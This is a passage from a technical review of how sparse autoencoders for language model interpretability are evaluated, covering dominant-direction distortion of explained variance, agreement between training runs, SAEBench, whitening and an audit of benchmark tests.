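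An SAE that reproduced only the dominant direction in Qwen would have an explained variance of 99.89%. In one set of GPT-2 runs, training collapsed, and the median SAE activated 0.05 latents per token and explained none of the variance outside the dominant direction. Its explained variance was still 95.4%.

An SAE might deserve credit for reconstructing the dominant direction because the model depends on it. Replacing the activation's component along this direction with its average raises the loss from 3.93 to 4.73 nats in GPT-2 and from 2.58 to 8.44 in Qwen. But in GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, replacing the component with its average for the token's position in the text leaves the loss almost unchanged, so it seems to contain little that these models need beyond that position. In Qwen it contains more, since the same replacement still raises the loss to 4.44.

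Preserving the dominant direction probably improves recovered cross-entropy too, because removing it does so much damage. Much of either score depends on a single number per token, which is little evidence about thousands of other latents.

### Latents that cancel one another

One latent along the dominant direction would be enough to reconstruct it for activations on one side of the mean, but a TopK SAE has no particular reason to learn that latent. Let $u$ be any unit direction at right angles to $v$, and tilt two latents away from $v$ by an angle $\theta$, one towards $u$ and the other away from it:

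$$d_+ = \cos\theta\; v + \sin\theta\; u, \qquad d_- = \cos\theta\; v - \sin\theta\; u$$

For any positive $a$, the two latents reproduce $av$ exactly:

$$a v = \frac{a}{2\cos\theta}\,d_+ + \frac{a}{2\cos\theta}\,d_-$$

The components along $u$ cancel. This works for every $u$ and every $\theta$ below 90 degrees, so there are infinitely many exact solutions. In a TopK SAE, the second latent adds no penalty as long as the reconstruction uses at most $k$ latents.

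Different training runs mostly use different latents to rebuild the dominant direction. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs from several random seeds and counted a latent as recurring if another run had a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. Each model had 38–106 latents that together rebuilt the dominant direction, about 1% of the latents in use. At most 2.6% of these recurred, compared with roughly half of all latents.

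These latents also dominate rankings of importance. Researchers often measure a latent's importance by setting it to zero and recording how much the model's loss rises. In the two-latent example with $\theta = 80°$, removing one latent leaves the other's component along $u$ uncancelled, and this component is 2.8 times as long as the activation. The squared error is then about $8.3a^2$, compared with $a^2$ when both latents are removed. Each latent therefore looks extremely important even though the pair contributes only $av$.

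In GPT-2, only 5.5% of the 50 most important latents recurred, compared with 47% of the whole dictionary. In Qwen, 6% and 48% did. To check the explanation, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top latent's contribution outside the dominant direction, which left the reconstruction of that direction intact. The loss still rose by 97% as much as when they removed the whole latent in GPT-2, and by 92% as much in Qwen. Disrupted cancellation therefore seems to explain most of the top latents' apparent importance in these models, though the share was lower in Llama-3.1-8B, at 71%.

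The way importance is measured also contributes to the problem. When Delisle and Tan replaced each active latent's value with another of its own positive values instead of zero, 83% of GPT-2's top 50 latents recurred without any change to the SAE. In Pythia-1.4B, only 27.5% recurred under the same measure.

### Nearly identical scores, different important latents

The two-latent example suggests that a penalty on the size of activations could make training runs agree. The two coefficients sum to $a/\cos\theta$, which is smallest when both latents point along $v$, so the penalty should discourage cancellation. In the earlier argument about width, the same triangle inequality favoured fusing independent concepts in ReLU SAEs, but here it favours the simplest description.

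Delisle and Tan tested this by adding a penalty $\beta\lVert z\rVert_1$ to the loss of TopK SAEs on GPT-2. They trained SAEs with five seeds at each of four penalty strengths and left the other settings unchanged.

| Penalty $\beta$ | Top 50 latents that recur | All latents that recur | $L_0$ | Explained variance | Unexplained outside the dominant direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | 45.8% | 64.00 | 99.516% | 13.94% |
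| 0.03 | 14.8% | 47.9% | 63.97 | 99.518% | 13.89% |
| 0.10 | 52.1% | 51.2% | 63.80 | 99.518% | 13.87% |
| 0.30 | 94.9% | 57.3% | 63.47 | 99.517% | 13.87% |

The share of the top 50 latents that recur from run to run rises from 6.4% to 94.9%, while $L_0$ and the reconstruction error each change by less than 1%. The four kinds of SAE would therefore occupy practically the same point on the frontier, and a researcher who looked only at their scores would have no reason to prefer the kind that finds the same important latents most consistently. Correcting explained variance for the dominant direction would not reveal the difference, because the error outside that direction also barely changes.

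The penalty could make every run learn the same wrong latents, so agreement between runs does not prove that the latents are correct. The number of latents with an intermediate component along the dominant direction rose from 65 to about 1,300 per SAE, and they still made up 73% of the top 50. The share of them that recurred rose from 3% to 72%. Their shared component along the dominant direction does not fully explain this agreement, because the average cosine similarity between matched pairs of top latents still rose from 0.17 to 0.83 after Delisle and Tan removed that component.

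The penalty is also sensitive to training settings. The GPT-2 runs that collapsed used the same $\beta$ of 0.3, but some training settings differed, including a limit on gradient size. Penalties on magnitude also cause shrinkage, and *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* also attributes permanently silent latents to them.

A comparison of SAE designs supports this. In the models with a strongly dominant direction, the top latents of TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs recurred less often than those SAEs' latents overall. In ReLU SAEs, 95–100% of the top 50 latents recurred in every model. In Gated SAEs, the share ranged from 11% in GPT-2 to 99% in Llama-3.1-8B. Adding a direct penalty on magnitudes, which Gated SAEs normally lack, raised the GPT-2 figure to 98%. The designs that replaced ReLU SAEs because they had better frontiers are therefore more prone to this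 problem.

Delisle and Tan also tried initializing one latent along the dominant direction without changing the objective. The median number of latents sharing that direction fell from 65 to 1, and 68% of the top 50 recurred. But the error outside the dominant direction rose from 14.9% to 16.5%, so the SAE that represented the dominant direction more simply would have scored worse on the frontier. The change also reduced the number of latents in use from about 2,900 to 2,100, which may explain some of the increase in error.

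### Removing the dominant direction

The main correction that Delisle and Tan propose, which they call bypass, takes the dominant direction out of the SAE's task. They estimate $v$ from the training activations, subtract each activation's component along it, and train the SAE on the rest. Before passing the reconstruction to the language model, they add the original component back:

$$\hat{x} = \bar{x} + b_D + W_D z + v\,v^\top(x - \bar{x})$$

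The latents $z$ now depend only on the part of the activation outside the dominant direction. In the models where the top latents had recurred less often than average, 73–99.5% of those latents now recurred.

Reconstruction improved most in Qwen, where the error outside the dominant direction fell by 34% and the increase in loss after splicing fell by 44%, from 0.115 to 0.065 nats. In the other models, those reductions were at most 5% and 11%. Even on ordinary tokens, Qwen's standard SAE used about 27 of its 64 active latents on directions partly aligned with the dominant one, compared with about three in GPT-2. Removing that direction therefore freed far more of the active latents in Qwen's SAE to represent other directions.

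The method stores one extra number per token, so a fair comparison gives the SAE only 63 active latents. With that restriction, the method kept 99% of the improvement in reconstruction on Qwen and 68–80% on the three other models tested. Explained variance hardly reflects the gain on Qwen, rising only from 99.963% to 99.976%.

Explained variance is also misleading when activations are whitened, meaning rescaled before training so that their directions have more equal variance. On Qwen, whitening cut the error outside the dominant direction by 39% and lowered the spliced loss, but it raised total reconstruction error to 2.4 times its previous value. Ranking the SAEs by explained variance would therefore have ruled out the whitened one, even though it reconstructed almost everything outside the dominant direction better.

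When ranking an existing SAE's latents by importance, researchers can exclude those with a noticeable component along the dominant direction. This removes less than 4% of the latents in use, and 77.5–96% of the new top 50 recur without retraining. Excluding these latents from the ranking does not change the dictionary, so researchers still need to report the error outside the dominant direction separately.

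Neither remedy makes the whole dictionary more correct. With bypass, the share of all latents that recur stays between 44% and 68%, and sparse probing accuracy changes by less than one percentage point on average in each model. Automated interpretability scores for the most important latents rise in GPT-2, Qwen and the Pythia models but fall in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. The evidence supports using bypass to correct a distorted score and ranking, and to actually improve reconstruction where the distortion is severe.

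The problem is smaller in the Gemma-2 models, where 87–92% of the top 50 latents recur without correction. Explained variance is still distorted in these models, because their total FVU understates the error outside the dominant direction by a factor of 3.3 to 4.5. In the final layer of Pythia-1.4B, the dominant direction accounts for only 11% of the variance, and 96% of the top latents recur.

Preparing the activations differently can almost remove the gap between the total FVU and the error outside the dominant direction. OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 normalise each activation before encoding it. The error outside the dominant direction is 1.03 times the total FVU when measured on normalised activations, compared with 10.9 times in the original space. Leaving out the first token reduces the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3–4% in GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, but the share in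 Qwen is still 99.7%.

Passage length also affects the scores. Delisle and Tan's main experiments use passages of at most 128 tokens, which contain an unusually high proportion of first tokens. A publicly released Pythia-160M SAE explained 97.6% of the variance on 128-token passages and 88.1% on 2,049-token passages, even though it reconstructed the activation outside the dominant direction slightly better on the longer ones. The error outside that direction was 8.1 times the total FVU on the short passages and 1.5 times on the long ones.

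## Whether better-scoring dictionaries do better on outside tests

If high fidelity is evidence of correct features, SAEs with a better tradeoff between sparsity and fidelity should also do better on tests that use an outside standard. Researchers can check this by scoring many SAEs both ways and comparing the rankings. The comparison is reliable only if the outside tests are, and some of the most popular ones have turned out not to be.

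### Board states as known concepts

An early comparison used models trained on board games, where the rules supply a list of concepts. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) studied two small transformers, one trained on 16 million human chess games and the other on 20 million random games of Othello. The models were given only lists of moves, but linear classifiers can recover the state of the board from their activations. A concept such as "there is a knight on f3" is therefore present in the activations, and anyone can check whether it applies by looking at the board.

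They trained more than 500 SAEs for each game and gave each SAE two scores. For coverage, they took the F1 score of the best latent for each board property and averaged these scores. For board reconstruction, they took every latent that identified a property with at least 95% precision and used these latents to rebuild positions from new games. The table shows the best results for piece positions.

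| | Chess: coverage | Chess: reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear classifiers | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Coverage is lower because it scores only the best single latent for each property, while board reconstruction can combine several. If five latents each detect a different fifth of the positions with a knight on f3, with no false positives, each has an F1 of 0.33, but together they detect the knight every time. The gap between the two scores suggests that the SAEs kept most of the information about the board but split it among many latents.

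Both scores fall sharply when the model has random weights, unlike explained variance in Heap and colleagues' experiments. However, Shi and colleagues point out that SAEs on the first layer of the chess model reached a board reconstruction of 0.52, although linear classifiers find little information about the board there. The score included pieces still on their starting squares, which are easy to guess. Shi and colleagues also note that coverage can be low because of the model rather than the SAE. On 6 of 15 strategic concepts, such as pins, even linear classifiers had an F1 below 0.95, and the SAEs did worst on those concepts.

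The outside scores broadly agreed with the frontier. The SAEs with the best outside scores were near the bend in the curve, where recovered cross-entropy is already high and $L_0$ is still low. Among SAEs in that region, the agreement was weaker. Doubling the dictionary from 4,096 to 8,192 latents barely changed the frontier but raised both coverage and board reconstruction. Gated SAEs recovered more cross-entropy than SAEs trained with p-annealing, a method that gradually changes the sparsity penalty to resemble a count of active latents, but the two had similar coverage.

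### SAEBench

SAEBench made the same kind of comparison on ordinary language models. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, using seven designs: ReLU, Gated, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka and p-annealing. Each had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents, and $L_0$ ranged from 20 to 1,000. Besides recovered cross-entropy, the benchmark has seven tests that use an outside standard.

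| Test | Procedure | Matryoshka best at usual sparsities? |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Classify labelled text with a few latents | Yes |
| Absorption | Check whether latents for a word's first letter fail on some words while other latents compensate | Yes |
| RAVEL | Change one attribute of an entity without changing others | Yes |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Delete latents for a misleading cue and see whether a biased classifier improves | Yes |
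| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Delete latents for one class and see whether only that class's classifier suffers | Yes |
| Automated interpretability | Describe a latent and predict where it fires | No |
| Unlearning | Suppress latents for biology and see whether the model loses only that knowledge | No |

At an $L_0$ below 100, BatchTopK SAEs had the best recovered cross-entropy, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, p-annealing and ReLU. ReLU also came last on absorption, RAVEL, SCR and TPP, so its low rank was a correct sign of a weak design. But Matryoshka, which ranked fifth, led five of the outside tests at an $L_0$ between about 40 and 200, and p-annealing beat Gated SAEs on absorption despite its lower recovered cross-entropy. Even ReLU was the best design at single-latent probing with 65,000 latents and an $L_0$ above 200.

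The nested training of Matryoshka SAEs helps to explain the conflict. In the earlier example of absorption, a standard SAE becomes sparser because its "country" latent does not fire on the 5% of inputs that mention Canada. Suppose that the innermost dictionary contains only the country latent and has to reconstruct the activation alone. If this latent does not fire on inputs that mention Canada, the squared error on each of them is 2 instead of 1, so the average error of the inner dictionary is 0.10 instead of 0.05. The nested loss therefore discourages absorption. It also encourages some hedging, because turning the latent's direction about 17 degrees towards Canada lowers the inner error to 0.035. A direction chosen for the small dictionary is not ideal for the full one, which probably makes the full reconstruction somewhat less accurate.

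As dictionaries grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, recovered cross-entropy and automated interpretability generally improved. Absorption got worse in every design, but only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. SCR scores fell for most designs but generally rose for Matryoshka SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that larger dictionaries split concepts into finer pieces. A researcher who chose the dictionary size by fidelity would often get latents that separate concepts less well.

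Allowing more active latents (a higher $L_0$) improves fidelity, RAVEL and TPP scores and reduces absorption, but a lower $L_0$ often makes latents easier for people to understand. Karvonen and colleagues recommend an $L_0$ of 50–150 as a compromise. Fidelity can therefore rise with several outside scores as $L_0$ increases within one design, but still not show which designs do better on those tests at the same $L_0$.

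Matryoshka's advantage often disappears at an $L_0$ above 200, and its lead on SCR did not appear in Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues attribute the missing SCR lead to the small model having learned the tested concepts poorly. Probing scores fell within a narrow range, so they separated designs poorly.

### Aligned training and whitening

Two newer methods change fidelity in opposite directions, and the papers that propose them both report better latents. Brzozowski and Chung motivate their constraint on each latent's encoder and decoder directions with a simple case. If an activation is $\alpha w$ and only the latent with decoder direction $w$ is active, exact reconstruction requires the encoder direction $v$ to return $\alpha$:

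$$v^\top(\alpha w) = \alpha \quad\Longrightarrow\quad v^\top w = 1$$

In ordinary SAEs, many latents have an inner product near 1, but a large group is near 0. Latents with higher values were more likely to have a close counterpart in another SAE (correlation 0.65) and were somewhat more interpretable (correlation 0.32). Besides improving fidelity, as described earlier, aligned training reduced the share of latents that never fire from about 20% to almost none in small ReLU dictionaries. It also made dictionaries from different training runs more alike.

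These results show that fidelity and other desirable properties can improve together, but they are weaker evidence that the features are more correct. A latent that never fires cannot reduce reconstruction error, so bringing it into use should improve fidelity whatever it represents. A correlation of 0.32 means that alignment accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in interpretability, and forcing every latent to be aligned need not make the poor ones meaningful. The paper's results on SCR, its outside test, were mixed for Gemma-2-2B.

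Whitening gives the opposite case. In *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, Sarawatula and Klindt (2025) rescale the activations so that all principal components have equal variance. They run the SAE on the rescaled activations but convert its output back before computing the reconstruction loss, so whitened and standard SAEs both minimise error in the original space. The table gives averages over both language models and all sizes and sparsities.

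| | ReLU | ReLU, whitened | TopK | TopK, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| Recovered cross-entropy | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.990 | 0.968 |
| Probing, one latent | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| SCR | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| TPP | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |

With whitening, the share of cross-entropy left unrecovered more than doubled for ReLU SAEs (from 2.0% to 4.6%) and more than tripled for TopK SAEs (from 1.0% to 3.2%), though Sarawatula and Klindt describe the loss of fidelity as minor. They suggest that whitening makes the SAE use some of its capacity on noise because it gives all directions equal importance. Probing scores still improved by about 0.055 for both types.

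The TopK results are the cleaner comparison because $L_0$ was the same with and without whitening. The ReLU pairs had the same penalty strength, but whitening changes the scale on which the penalty acts, so their $L_0$ may have differed. The large gains in SCR and TPP occurred only in the ReLU pairs. Probing improved in both, which is good evidence that an SAE can isolate labelled concepts better while reconstructing activations worse.

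Sarawatula and Klindt also simulated data with two sparse sources in two dimensions. The sparsest dictionary differed from the true one before whitening and nearly matched it afterwards. This is a much easier case than a language model, because whitening can make two directions orthogonal in two dimensions but can't do so for thousands of directions in a space with fewer dimensions than directions.

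### Agreement between training runs

Another outside check, which needs no labels, is whether SAEs trained from different random starts learn the same latents. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, counted a latent as shared only if its encoder and decoder directions both matched those of the same latent in the other SAE, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 30% of latents were shared between TopK SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, and 42% were shared between SAEs with 32,000 latents on Pythia-160M.

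Even with nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in any one SAE had no match in the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of reappearing in each other run, only about 1% would have been missing from all eight. Some latents therefore appear in almost every run, while others seem specific to one.

Paulo and Belrose found that agreement between training runs fell as they added latents or raised $k$, both of which normally improve reconstruction. Longer training increased agreement. Runs of ReLU or Gated SAEs agreed more than runs of TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity, although TopK usually has better fidelity than ReLU. A dictionary with a better tradeoff between sparsity and reconstruction is therefore not necessarily more reproducible.

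This may be partly because the disputed latents contribute little to the scores. According to *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), stable latents carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Unstable latents mostly respond to rare surface patterns, and removing any one of them has little effect. When the researchers built new SAEs from latents pooled across runs, higher explained variance came with greater stability, so the two goals need not conflict.

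Reproducibility can also take much longer to develop than good reconstruction. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained SAEs on a small transformer that performs arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction loss stopped improving within 20 epochs (passes through the data), but the similarity between dictionaries kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and levelled off at 0.73, compared with about 0.30 for random dictionaries. The ICML workshop paper *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* adds that even when longer training brings decoder directions into agreement, agreement on when latents fire and what they do lags behind.

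Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* that papers should report agreement between runs alongside reconstruction and sparsity. That would be useful, but runs can agree on the wrong latents. Principal component analysis, for example, gives the same directions on every run when the variances are distinct, but those directions need not correspond to any concept.

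Agreement between runs can also come from the training procedure. Liu found that restarting silent latents raised the similarity between runs to 0.888 at epoch 10, but it then fell below the level reached without restarts. Archetypal SAEs are designed to make runs agree, but Brzozowski and Chung attribute the design's reported stability to a shared starting point. Studies of reproducibility therefore need independent starts and a comparison with random dictionaries.

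Low agreement does not prove that latents are wrong, either. Paulo and Belrose found interpretable latents that had no counterpart in another run, including one for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* found that, on synthetic data with multidimensional features, different SAEs recovered the right subspace but divided it differently. Low agreement does, however, count against treating any one dictionary as the complete list of the model's features.

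### An audit of the outside tests

If outside tests disagree with the frontier, the tests could be at fault. In May 2026, Chanin checked six of SAEBench's tests, including a newer version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of five. The audit used three approaches:

- To measure noise, he scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds.
- To measure how well the tests separate SAEs, he scored SAEs throughout training, including four variants of the Matryoshka design with three training runs each.
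- To measure validity, he compared scores on synthetic data with how well each SAE had recovered the known features.

The noise varied greatly between tests. On a 65,000-latent SAE for Gemma-2-2B, a difference between two single scores had to be at least 0.035 to be reliable in ordinary single-latent probing, but only 0.004 in the 113-dataset version. TPP was the noisiest test, with a standard deviation between repeated scores equal to 39% of their average when it removed ten latents.

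TPP and SCR also failed more basic checks. With 500 latents removed, both scores fell as SAEs trained. With ten removed, the standard setting for SCR, its score still fell during training for two of the four SAEs in one comparison. On synthetic data, TPP with ten latents removed barely correlated with recovery of the true directions (−0.03). SCR's correlation was 0.65 with ten removed but −0.64 with 500. Even with ten removed, SCR ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. Chanin recommends against using either test.

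Sparse probing did much better. Across tasks based on features the SAE could at least partly represent, its correlation with recovery of the true directions ranged from 0.48 to 0.87. Probing can identify poor dictionaries, but its main weakness is that it has trouble ranking good ones, because nearly all of them score close to the maximum. With 16 latents, almost every trained SAE detected single features with over 99% accuracy, although the SAEs' recovery scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

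Chanin also made two deliberately broken versions of a trained SAE. In one, he shuffled the decoder directions, so latents fired at the same times as before but added the wrong directions to the reconstruction. In the other, he replaced the weights with random ones and kept $L_0$ the same.

| Test | Original SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
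| Probing with 113 datasets, five latents | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Probing and automated interpretability do not penalize an SAE whose decoder directions have been shuffled so that nearly every latent has the wrong one, because neither test uses the decoder. Reconstruction loss would reveal the error, so a fidelity score is a useful additional check that the directions fit the latents' activity. RAVEL also detected the shuffle, but it needs a real language model, so Chanin could not compare its results with known features.

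The audit weakens several of the results above. Matryoshka loses two of its five wins in SAEBench, those on SCR and TPP. It keeps its wins on absorption, RAVEL and probing, though Chanin did not audit the absorption test because it diagnoses one specific failure. Aligned training loses its evidence from SCR, and whitening loses its largest reported gains. Whitening's improvement in probing, however, is larger than the smallest reliable difference between single scores, and it is an average over many SAEs. There is therefore still evidence that fidelity and outside quality can diverge, but it comes from fewer tests than the original papers used.

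### Precision without validity

None of the outside tests separated SAEs as clearly as reconstruction loss did. Only seven of 34 scores reliably showed differences among the four Matryoshka variants beyond the random variation between runs. Four of the seven were fidelity scores, two were versions of the 113-dataset probing test, and one was a RAVEL score. On several other scores, including single-latent probing with the original datasets, a different variant was best in each of the three training runs.

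Reconstruction loss is precise because it averages a simple quantity over a very large number of tokens and needs no labels, fitted classifier or judge model, so its precision alone is not a reason to rely on it. If a change to the Matryoshka design puts more constraints on the dictionary, reconstruction loss can measure very precisely how much worse reconstruction becomes without indicating whether the latents became more correct.

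A standard result from measurement theory separates the two properties. Let $\rho$ be the correlation that a score would have with true quality if it had no random noise, and let $R$ be its reliability, the share of its variance that reflects stable differences between SAEs. The correlation that researchers observe is then

$$r = \rho\sqrt{R}$$

If a probing test has $\rho = 0.8$ but a reliability of 0.5, its observed correlation with quality is 0.57. Averaging four independent measurements raises the reliability to 0.8 and the correlation to 0.72. A perfectly repeatable score with $\rho = 0.2$ has an observed correlation of 0.2 no matter how many measurements researchers average. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows $\rho$ for reconstruction loss on a language model. On synthetic data, $\rho$ can be low. For example, Matching Pursuit SAEs explained the most variance but recovered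 features badly.

Improving the outside tests is therefore more promising than relying more on fidelity. The 113-dataset version of probing shows that more data and better-fitted classifiers can remove much of the noise. But repeated measurement cannot remove systematic flaws, such as scores that do not depend on the decoder or the high scores that *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* obtained with frozen dictionaries.

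SAEs also do worse than simpler methods on some practical tasks. Chanin cites 2025 work by Kantamneni and colleagues, who found that classifiers built on SAE latents did worse than ordinary logistic regression when data were scarce, labels were noisy or test conditions changed, and Google DeepMind reported a similar result on a safety-related task. Better fidelity alone could not give SAEs an advantage, because even a perfect reconstruction contains only the information already in the original activation, which the ordinary classifier uses directly. Any advantage would have to come from how the latents organise that information. When reconstruction is imperfect, the score does not show which information is missing, because, as *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* points out, SAEs with equal error and sparsity can preserve different linearly readable signals.
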